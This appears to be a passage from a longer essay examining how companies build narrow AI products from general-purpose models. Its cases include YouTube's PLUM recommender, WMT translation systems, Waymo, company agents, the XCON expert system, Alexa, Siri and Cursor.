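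None of this shows that the feed contains any of what Grok-1 learned. X's January documentation called the published transformer a "sample" implementation, and the trained network that came with the May release is a miniature with two layers, compared with 64 in Grok-1. X has not published the weights that run the feed, so outsiders can't tell whether their training began from a language model or from random numbers. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from a German institute for media research, also finds it unclear what role Grok plays in choosing posts. X's description "Grok-based" is therefore good evidence that the feed and Grok-1 share an architecture, but no evidence that they share weights.

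### YouTube's video recommendations

Google built a video recommender for YouTube from the weights as well as the architecture of Gemini, its general-purpose model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini was adapted and reports that the resulting system now serves several of YouTube's main pages.

YouTube's previous best retrieval model was already a transformer, but almost all of its weights were in tables that store a separate vector for each of some ten million videos. The network itself held only 0.4% of the weights. In PLUM it holds 90%, because a language model can't have ten million extra words in its vocabulary and needs a more compact way to refer to a video. The adaptation has three steps:

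1. Software gives each video a short code made of new tokens. It summarises the video's content as a vector and picks the closest of 2,048 reference vectors, which gives the first token. The second token describes what the first one missed, using a list of 1,024, and so on with ever shorter lists. Two videos about baking bread might be 1207-88-301 and 1207-88-45. Training also gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together.
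2. Engineers add these tokens to Gemini's vocabulary and continue its pre-training on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the examples are viewing histories, and the other half link the codes to titles, descriptions and captions. The model still predicts the next token, which may now be part of a word or part of a video.
3. They fine-tune the model to produce the code of the video that a user clicked next, given the user's history and current context. A hand-crafted reward determines which clicks are worth including in training.

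In use, the model generates several codes, and the system looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5% of the codes match no video. PLUM as described covers only retrieval, so other software then ranks the suggestions.

The researchers trained the same network four ways to find out how much Gemini's earlier training contributed. The table shows how often the model's first ten suggestions included the video a user watched next, on data from the day after the training period.

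| Starting weights | Fine-tuning only | Continued pre-training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from Gemini's weights helped in both columns, but the gain shrank from 0.04 without continued pre-training on YouTube's data to 0.01 with it. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller gain may be noise. YouTube's data helped more than Gemini's weights did, whichever weights the network started from. The network that started from random weights also learned some language during continued pre-training, which included the titles and captions of a great many videos.

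This resembles the findings on time series, where pretraining on text helped most when a forecaster had little data of its own. Few companies have as much data as YouTube, so a small video site that adapted a language model might depend far more on the model's pretraining, though He and colleagues did not test this.

In live tests, the researchers added PLUM's suggestions to YouTube's existing pool. For a fair comparison, they added the same number of extra suggestions from the best existing model to another version of the pool.

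| Change from using PLUM | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Users who engaged | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click-through rate | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

Most of these gains are small percentages but substantial on a site with billions of users. They show that PLUM is a useful addition to the old system, but they don't show that it could replace that system. The live tests did not include a version that started from random weights, so the gains also can't be credited to Gemini's knowledge of language. The new video codes and the larger network may account for most of the improvement.

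PLUM also recommended a wider range of videos. Among long videos, 95% of the suggestions shown on screen were spread across 2.6 times as many different videos as with the older model. Among Shorts, they were spread across 13 times as many. People watched a larger fraction of each long video but for less time, which suggests that PLUM favoured shorter ones.

PLUM uses a much larger network than the old model, but training it took less than 55% as much computation. It learned from about 250 million examples a day, compared with several billion for the old model. The computation figure appears to cover the regular training on new data but not Gemini's original pre-training. Leaving that out is reasonable for Google, which had already trained Gemini, so YouTube only had to adapt it.

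### Translation

The transformer, the architecture behind general-purpose AI, began as a design for the narrow task of translation. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 Google paper that introduced it, tested it mainly on English–German and English–French sentences from WMT, an annual translation contest. The network had an encoder, which processed the original sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one token at a time. Most chatbots now use only a decoder, trained on text of every kind, and many translation systems use weights from general-purpose models.

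*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) compares 60 translation systems. Entrants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, which were language models and popular online services. Most entrants used large language models, usually by fine-tuning them. Professional annotators judged the translations in 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model not specialised for translation, which was among the winners in 14 pairs. Human translations were among the winners in only six.

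Automatic scores can be misleading, as the same contest showed. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised system from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Human judges rated it considerably lower than the leading systems, although it won 10 pairs within the category that restricts what entrants may use.

Consumer services have moved in the same direction, at least according to their owners. Google announced in December 2025 that Google Translate had begun to use Gemini, for instance to handle idioms.

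Alibaba's Qwen team built its entry for the 2026 WMT translation contest by heavily specialising a general model. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes how the team started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a general language model with 14 billion weights, and put it through further pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. The team then added software to preserve the structure of documents and check the output. The contest had also become broader, requiring entrants to follow instructions about formality, glossaries and style, and to translate text inside formats such as JSON without breaking them. These tasks call for abilities that general models acquire anyway.

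In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) specialise the procedure around the model. Their language models write a translation, revise it repeatedly to produce a pool of candidates, and then vote on the candidates in pairs. GenCluster's tournament for computer programs uses much the same idea.

The most detailed comparison on the 2026 test texts comes from Tencent, which makes one of the specialist systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026) covers 20 language pairs and omits three pairs that include small languages such as Ligurian. The main score is the average of two AI judges' ratings, with a third AI judge used as a check. "Reasoning" marks models that generated lengthy reasoning before translating.

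| System | Type | Main score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | General | 92.57 | 83.46 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | General | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 86.88 | 81.28 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Specialist | 85.63 | 81.07 |
| Index-Translate-35B-A3B | Specialist | 81.66 | 81.53 |
| Qwen-MT-Flash | Commercial service | 77.77 | 80.05 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.53 | 66.96 |

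General models lead, but the size of the lead is doubtful. The winner, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the two main judges, and the other was an older Qwen model. On the check, the top five systems are within two and a half points of one another, and Index-Translate moves ahead of Hy-MT3. Tencent also tested its main scoring method on pairs of Chinese and English translations. The method preferred the same translation as experts about 60% of the time, which is better than the average annotator's 55% but not much better than chance. Given what happened to Shy-hunyuan-MT, differences of a point or two in the table mean very little.

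The specialist's cost advantage is easier to believe. Hy-MT3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its weights for each token, and Tencent estimates that Qwen3.8-Max needs more than 30 times as much computation per translation, even without extended reasoning. A company that translates millions of pages has good reason to choose the specialist, as the earlier cost model would predict.

Its weakness was on long Chinese and English texts that demand background knowledge, where it scored 88.93 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.30 without reasoning. Tencent suggests that larger models have more room to store facts about the world. The result fits Drexler's expectation about translation, and it shows why a very small specialist model can't drop everything except grammar and vocabulary.

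Tencent's game translation product has to preserve the tags and placeholders in game text, which stand for things like a player's name, because a damaged tag can crash the game. Human graders found terminology errors in 0.08% of samples from Tencent's Hy-MT3-30B-A3B and 0.54% of samples from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall scores were much closer, at 89.6 and 88.7. Tencent trained its model on game text and designed the evaluation with the team behind its own game *Honor of Kings*, so another publisher might see a smaller benefit.

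### Driving

Waymo and Tesla sell narrow products whose mistakes can kill people. Both companies say that learned networks now handle much of the driving, but neither publishes the code or weights in its cars, so what follows relies on their own statements.

In the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024, Tesla announced that a single neural network now drove on city streets. Tesla had trained the network on millions of video clips, and it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. This large reported reduction in hand-engineering fits the pattern that Sutton described, but Tesla did not claim in the notes that the network shared weights with general-purpose AI.

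Waymo claimed a more direct connection in a December 2025 account of its technology. It described a foundation model for driving in which one component reacts quickly to sensor data and another, a vision-language model trained using Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes. Waymo distils large versions of its models into smaller ones that can run in a car. A separate software layer checks the planned path before the car follows it.

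Waymo's design therefore combines some knowledge from a general model with a check that does not depend on the learned driver. Tesla's notes mention no such check, but they are only a few lines written for customers, so they are poor evidence that none exists. Waymo's statement also leaves unclear how much Gemini contributes. The vision-language component may affect the driving constantly or only when the car encounters something unusual, such as a vehicle on fire.

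### Agents inside companies

An agent is a product in which a language model uses tools to do a task in several steps. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents what they use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the survey figures are based on fewer answers.

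Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used a language model without any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of their own. Seventeen relied on closed models, mostly from the leading developers. Five teams did some fine-tuning, but four of these also used unmodified models in the same product. Only one team, which worked on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning for its purpose.

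So most of these products resemble the furniture shop's prompted assistant, with a general model's weights inside a narrow product layer. People still build that layer largely by hand. In the survey, 34% wrote their prompts entirely by hand and another 45% had help from a language model. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests for doctors always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model can vary how it does each step but can't depart from that sequence.

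Teams also limit how long an agent can work alone. Among 60 survey respondents, 68% said that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Some teams let an agent read data but not change it, or required an expert to approve its suggestions. The teams gave reliability as their main reason. They accepted a less capable product so that they could control its behaviour, and they often had no quick automatic way to check whether an answer was right. These limits may have loosened since, because the models of 2025 were considerably weaker than today's.

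The teams had practical reasons for not changing the models' weights. Fine-tuning takes work, and a team has to repeat it whenever it moves to a new model. Two teams found that the supplied model was already good enough. The price of frontier models hardly mattered to most teams, because the alternative was paying for an hour of a doctor's or senior engineer's time. The furniture shop's alternative to calling a rented model, by contrast, was calling a cheap specialized model.

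Among the exceptions, a team with a heavy load of infrastructure maintenance fine-tuned an open model and ran it on processors the company already owned. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had adapted their models. Some chemistry products paired a general model with one trained for the field. A separate specialized model should be worth its cost when volume is high, speed is essential or the data is unusual, but there are far too few cases here to establish a pattern.

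Changing models still took work when the models were rented. Prompts and tests come to depend on how a particular model behaves, so an upgrade can break a workflow that used to work. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

The figure of 14 in 20, or 70%, describes the teams sampled and can't be generalized to all commercial AI. Even a random sample of this size would leave a range of roughly 48% to 85%, and this sample was not random. The researchers started with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there, and company policies limited who could talk to them. They advertised the survey at events, on a course about agents, and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. All of them had reached at least a pilot, so failed projects are missing.

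A more basic limitation is that the study included only agents that use language models. It could not have included a bank's small fraud detector trained from scratch, or a factory's network that spots scratches on glass. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence about how leading teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### What each product shares

All of these products are trained by gradient descent, as general-purpose systems are, so the table covers the other three layers. The entries for Tesla and Waymo are based on the statements described above.

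| Product | Architecture | Trained weights | Product layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's feed | Ported from Grok-1, with different inputs and a special attention mask | Unpublished, so any sharing is unknown | Its own coefficients, filters and author-diversity rule |
| YouTube's PLUM | Shared with Gemini 1.5 | Start from Gemini, then change in two further rounds of training | Its own video codes, lookup and later ranking |
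| Qwen-MT-Lumen | Shared with Qwen3 | Start from Qwen3-14B-Base, then change through extensive training | Its own handling of document structure and final check |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, version 12 | A neural network of unpublished design | No stated link to a general model | Largely undisclosed |
| Waymo's driver | Partly a vision-language model | One component trained with the help of Gemini | A separate check on the planned path |
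| Agents of 14 interviewed teams | Identical to a general model's | Identical to a general model's | Their own prompts, tools, fixed steps and human approval |

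## What companies built under pressure to ship

The reasons developers built a product a certain way are easier to find in company histories than in the product itself. One of the best-documented histories begins in 1978 at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker that could not check its customers' orders fast enough.

### XCON and its deadline

DEC let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Technical editors had to find the missing or incompatible parts in each order and work out where the 90 or so components would go. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that three attempts to automate this with ordinary programming failed. The fourth attempt, led by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, was R1, later called XCON. It was an expert system, a program that applies a large set of rules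 taken from human experts.

The project started with both a general and a narrow approach. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recalls that DEC would not pay until it had seen a demonstration. His colleague Mike Rychener set out to write a program with a general understanding of computer architecture, while McDermott wrote the demonstration, which took about three person-months and contained about 250 rules. Rychener's work led to a system for describing computer structures, but DEC used McDermott's rules in its factories.

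After the demonstration in April 1979, McDermott guessed that an adequate version would take four or five months. The guess "somehow became a commitment" to deliver a program by the end of September that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and was easy to extend. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare.

McDermott met it by engineering the program by hand. He showed its output to DEC's experts, asked what was wrong, and turned their answers into rules. One rule, much simplified, made the program check for panel space if the next part was a certain kind of terminal connector and a suitable slot was free. By September there were 750 rules. To his surprise, the program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. For two subtasks he wrote fixed routines instead of rules, because the experts insisted, wrongly, that they had told him everything.

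In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent four person-months rewriting the program. They cut it to about 500 rules, even though the new version could do more. McDermott blames the old version's clutter on the way experts reveal what they know, a little at a time and only when they see a mistake, so a team with no deadline might have ended up rewriting it too.

The program did well in its formal test, with 12 easily corrected mistakes in 50 orders, but it did worse in regular use. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two-fifths of the reports came from wrong input or a misunderstanding, so about a quarter of all orders had real faults. People at DEC had expected at least 90% to be right. McDermott had also built the program to complete an incomplete order by adding the missing parts, but the factories wanted to assemble what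 they had and ask the customer about the rest.

### What the rules cost to maintain

XCON saved DEC more than it cost to build. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) puts the savings at $25 million a year by 1986, in labour and facilities, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same figure. Neither explains who calculated it or whether it allows for the cost of running XCON, so it is best read as DEC's own estimate of the gross benefit. Bobrow and colleagues say that DEC put more than 50 person-years into the system. Even at a generous $200,000 each, 50 person-years would cost $10 million, less than five months of the reported savings.

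The bill for maintenance kept growing, however, because the number of rules did.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The jump in the last row is suspiciously large for one year, and the 1986 figure may already have been old when it appeared. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the roughly 2,500 rules added to the original system improved what it already did. Another 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the system's task to include cable layout and floor planning. People had to write rules for each of these changes, which is the weakness of hand-built solutions that Voss and Jovanović describe.

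Existing rules also went out of date. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC designed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the most serious drawback of the approach.

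DEC also had to find people who could do the work. Polit, a DEC engineer, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the first maintenance group had no background in AI, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later set up a training programme with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

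Polit's article also contains the clearest evidence of commercial pressure on research. DEC formed a small group of AI specialists to build systems for its other departments, funded it for two years, and expected it to support itself from those departments' budgets afterwards. Polit says this arrangement favoured short projects with quick results over longer ones that could have supported a wider class of applications. He and others then persuaded DEC to set up a central AI organisation and change how it funded the work. Decades later, Peter Voss made much the same complaint about his telephone company.

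### One engine for blood infections and aircraft wings

XCON's knowledge was narrow, but it ran on general software. McDermott wrote it in OPS, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon that could express rules about any subject. He says the choice was never in question, because his group wanted to try OPS on a realistic task.

A Stanford program called MYCIN took this separation further. It diagnosed blood infections and recommended drugs by working backwards from a question. To decide which bacterium was responsible, it looked for rules that named a bacterium, then checked their conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. The part that chained the rules together, called the inference engine, was supposed to contain no medical knowledge. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, Bill van Melle began testing this claim in 1974 by replacing the medical rules with fifteen rules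 about a Pontiac car's horn circuit, based on the manufacturer's service manual.

The engine worked, although van Melle found a few places where its programmers had built in medical assumptions, for instance by using "organism" to mean any cause. The version without MYCIN's rules became EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN". This kind of software, an inference engine without rules, is called a shell. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reports that people had used EMYCIN in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

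In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore describe how much work reusing the EMYCIN engine saved. SACON, with 170 rules, advised engineers on simulating the stresses in structures such as a Boeing 747 wing. Setting out the knowledge took about two person-months of the expert's time, and writing and testing the rules took about as long again. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, had 63 rules and took three days. Neither system needed significant reprogramming of the engine's consultation and explanation facilities.

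The three days spent on CLOT are less impressive because its knowledge came from a third-year medical student and no specialist had yet corrected it. At DEC, most of the rules handled special cases. Still, the two projects show that products for unrelated fields could share an engine in the 1970s, without neural networks.

Expert systems built on the same shell could not share knowledge. An inference engine is more like a learning algorithm or an architecture than a set of trained weights, because it works in every field but contains no knowledge of any of them. SACON gained nothing from MYCIN's rules about blood. A foundation model, by contrast, comes with knowledge of many fields. The shells saved firms from rewriting the inference engine, which was the easiest part of an expert system to reuse, but firms still had to interview experts, write the rules and maintain them.

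### Alexa's skills

Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa in 2014 in the Echo speaker, and a year later began letting outside developers add abilities called skills. To make one, a developer listed the requests the skill should handle, wrote sample phrases for each, marked the words that could vary, and wrote the code that produced the answer. A furniture shop might have defined a request called "track order", with "where is my sofa" as a sample phrase and "sofa" as the variable word. Amazon supplied the speech recognition, the voice, and the software that matched a sentence to a request.

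The arrangement resembled an expert-system shell. All skills shared the learned speech and language software, so they all benefited when Amazon improved it. But nothing a developer put into one skill helped with another. Amazon counted more than 100,000 skills by 2019, and device owners usually had to know a skill's name to use it.

Amazon also had trouble making money from Alexa. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the company's devices business, which includes the Echo, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. In June 2024, Mihail Eric, a former research scientist at Alexa AI, wrote about why he thought Amazon had missed the chance to lead in conversational AI. He described many small teams working separately, sometimes on the same problems. Every scientific project had to serve a product, and Eric's team was expected to show results within a quarter, even though its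 job was to make experimental bets on Alexa's future. He says this was impossible without shortcuts, so the team kept reshaping its projects around measures that looked useful to customers.

This is very close to the trap that Voss and Jovanović describe, and Eric had no stake in their theory. But he was only one employee, and he left before Amazon turned seriously to large language models. *Fortune* spoke to more than a dozen former employees in 2024 and heard similar complaints about organisation, as well as complaints about data and computing power. Amazon disputed the magazine's account.

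In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around large language models. Software sends each request to whichever model seems suitable, from a set that includes Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Alexa+ still has hand-built parts, including what Amazon describes as "experts", which are groups of instructions, software connections and other systems for jobs such as controlling lights or booking a table. A year after the announcement, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States.

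So Amazon still divided the work between the model and hand-built software, but gave the model more of it. Under the old design, developers had to foresee how people might ask for something. A language model can interpret requests that nobody foresaw, but engineers still have to connect it reliably to the lights and the restaurant. The teams in Pan's survey of agents divided the work in much the same way.

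### Siri's two systems

Apple advertised new Siri features before they worked. In June 2024 it announced a version of the assistant that would draw on a user's messages and calendar, take account of what was on the screen, and carry out tasks in several apps. It promoted these features with that autumn's iPhone, but in March 2025 it postponed them, saying only that it expected to release them "in the coming year".

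Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told staff in August 2025 that Apple had tried to build Siri by combining two systems, one for existing commands such as setting a timer and another based on a large language model, according to Bloomberg. The combination did not reach the quality Apple wanted, and the company rebuilt Siri on a single new architecture. Adding a general system to the old narrow one probably slowed Apple down, though it must have looked like the quicker way to ship.

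Apple then turned to Google for its general-purpose model. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. These models would help run a more personal Siri, promised for later that year, on Apple's devices and private servers.

"Based on" could mean that Apple would run a copy of Gemini's weights, fine-tune them, or distil them into a smaller network for the phone, and the announcement did not specify which. In all three cases, Siri's core technology would come from a competitor's general-purpose model. Apple is one of the richest companies in the world and had been training its own language models, yet in its hurry it chose to pay for a competitor's model instead of building a narrow or general-purpose system itself. But quality may have mattered as much as speed, since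 Apple had already missed its date by the time it signed the deal.

### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. Its developer, Anysphere, began in 2023 with a modified version of Microsoft's free code editor and general-purpose models rented from OpenAI and later Anthropic. Almost all of the AI was therefore shared with general-purpose products. Anysphere itself worked on the software around the models, such as the part that chooses which of a customer's code to send to them.

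Anysphere soon started training models for jobs that were too frequent or too urgent for a large rented model. One such job was rewriting a file after a general model had planned the change. In 2024 Anysphere fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 to do only that. Most of an edited file is the same as the original, so the software used the original text as a guess at the output and had the model check many tokens at once. This raised the speed to about 1,000 tokens a second.

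Another model suggests the programmer's next edit. By September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day, far above any threshold in the cost model described earlier. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so Anysphere used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to stay silent. A suggestion that the programmer accepted earned 0.75, a rejected one cost 0.25, and silence earned nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

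0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Anysphere reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. People set the threshold by choosing the two rewards, but the model had to learn which suggestions programmers would accept.

The harder jobs stayed with rented models for longer. Relying on these models became expensive as they began to work on a task for many minutes and use far more tokens. In mid-2025 Anysphere changed its subscriptions to charge by usage, and apologised to customers who had received unexpected bills. By then its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had also become its competitors by selling their own coding agents.

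In October 2025 Anysphere released Composer, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write software inside Cursor. Composer 2 followed in March 2026. Outsiders soon discovered that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a general model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published, and Anysphere confirmed this. An employee said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Anysphere's own training.

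That proportion shows how much work a specialist can put into a model, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of Composer 2's ability came from Anysphere. The base model supplied the architecture, the starting weights, and whatever the model could do before it was trained on any tasks from Cursor. In the terms used by Laufer and colleagues, Anysphere had gone from being close to a free-rider to being a large contributor, without building its own general core.

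Companies that rent a model can lose access to it. In August 2026, after SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. A supplier can't take back weights that a customer has already downloaded, so companies have a reason to specialise an open model apart from accuracy and price per call. OpenAI's notice gave Cursor a reason to do more of its own training, though still on a general-purpose model that someone else had built.

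### Buying practice for saleable skills

The companies that make general models are also under pressure to sell, and they have begun buying reinforcement-learning environments to train their models for particular jobs. Each environment consists of a simulated workplace, a set of tasks, and a program that grades the results. An environment for the furniture shop might contain a copy of the order database and a message from a customer whose table is missing a leg. The model could take any steps, and would earn a reward if the right refund appeared in the database and no other order had changed.

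TechCrunch, citing *The Information*, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Some developers build their own. Microsoft AI (2026) calls its system a "hill-climbing machine". It combines data, environments, rewards and tests to turn model development into repeated optimisation "on a specified domain". Its first product was MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model.

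Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, argued in December 2025 that this spending points to a weakness in the models. Companies now exist to build environments for training AI models to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. Patel points out that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use at work. He reasons that training these skills into models beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

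One of Patel's examples concerns a biologist whose work includes finding macrophages, a type of immune cell, on microscope slides. An AI researcher told her that this was easy to automate because image classification is a standard problem. Patel replied that her job involves many such small skills, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody could afford to build a training programme for each.

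On this view, building environments is still a form of hand-engineering, because humans go through the economy one task at a time even though they no longer write the rules. Environments do resemble DEC's system in that one made for a particular accounting program also goes out of date when the program changes. But McDermott put the experts' solution into XCON, whereas the builder of an environment supplies a problem and a way to mark the answer, and the model has to find the solution. By the definition of hand-engineering used here, only the marking program clearly counts, though the choice of tasks may too.

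Whether that difference matters depends on how well training transfers. Practice with one accounting program may help a model only with that program, in which case a laboratory that buys a thousand training environments gets a thousand narrow skills stored in one network. If the practice also helps with programs the model has never seen, the environments teach more general skills, much as textbook exercises do.

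Several researchers think it does help. Yao writes in *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", and that one recipe now works for software engineering, competition mathematics, creative writing and operating a computer. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, on how this might happen. Models trained on mathematical and programming puzzles with checkable answers learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when something fails, which is useful in many fields.

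Yao's claim is easy to overstate, because a general recipe can still produce separate narrow skills, as AlphaGo's did. *The Second Half* attributes most of the transfer between domains to the knowledge a model acquires in language pre-training, which earlier agents lacked. Even with that knowledge, simply training a model on computer use or video games generalised poorly, because these are further from the text of the internet.

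Controlled experiments support this more limited version. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved in mathematics showed little gain in other fields. They then trained two versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of task, while the version trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. This is good evidence for the reply to Patel, since environments use reinforcement learning. However, it comes from a single family of models, and training in mathematics may carry over to other tasks unusually well.

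*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covered more fields, using 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas. Models improved in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other areas. In logic puzzles, simulation and tables, which are rarer in that data, they made meaningful progress only when trained on the same kind of problem.

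Patel's worry therefore seems weakest for work that resembles what people write about online, and strongest for an unusual program inside one company or the slides in one laboratory. None of these experiments used the commercial environments. An AI lab could settle much of the question by training a model on every accounting program but one, then testing it on the one left out. It would also need to train a control model on something unrelated with the same amount of computation.

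Patel's two alternatives also leave out an ordinary commercial motive. A company may expect its models to learn on the job in five years and still buy an Excel environment now, because customers will pay for Excel work this year. The purchase may therefore reflect the company's need for revenue, the limits of its technology, or both, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

### Reading company histories

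XCON became famous because it worked, so its history alone is a poor guide to how hand-built systems fared. It was hard to maintain but highly profitable, while companies quietly switched off other systems. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, corrected for some of this bias by telephoning to find out what had become of the commercial systems in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were thriving.

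Gill's explanation makes these failures weak evidence against hand-engineering, because most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically. The more important causes were managerial, such as users not accepting the system, developers leaving, and companies changing their priorities. Some of these causes are partly technical. Losing a developer does more damage when the product consists of thousands of rules that only a few people understand, and Gill lists the handover from development to maintenance among the problems. Others are not specific to hand-engineering, since a company can also lose interest in a good general system.

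The catalogue could not remove the bias completely, because it listed only applications that somebody had heard of, and Gill could study only those he managed to trace. Recent histories rely on sources that may be biased in other ways. Much of what outsiders know about Alexa comes from former employees, who had reasons to remember the disagreements, and what they know about Cursor's models comes largely from the company that sells them.

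A history also cannot show what would have happened under less pressure. Amazon's developers wrote skills by hand when no language model could have done the job, so even a patient company with unlimited money might have done the same in 2015. Competition in voice assistants and coding tools grew more intense after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, yet Amazon, Apple and Anysphere all put a general model at the centre of the product once there was one they could rent, license or download. This is some evidence that pressure by itself does not push companies towards hand-built narrow systems.
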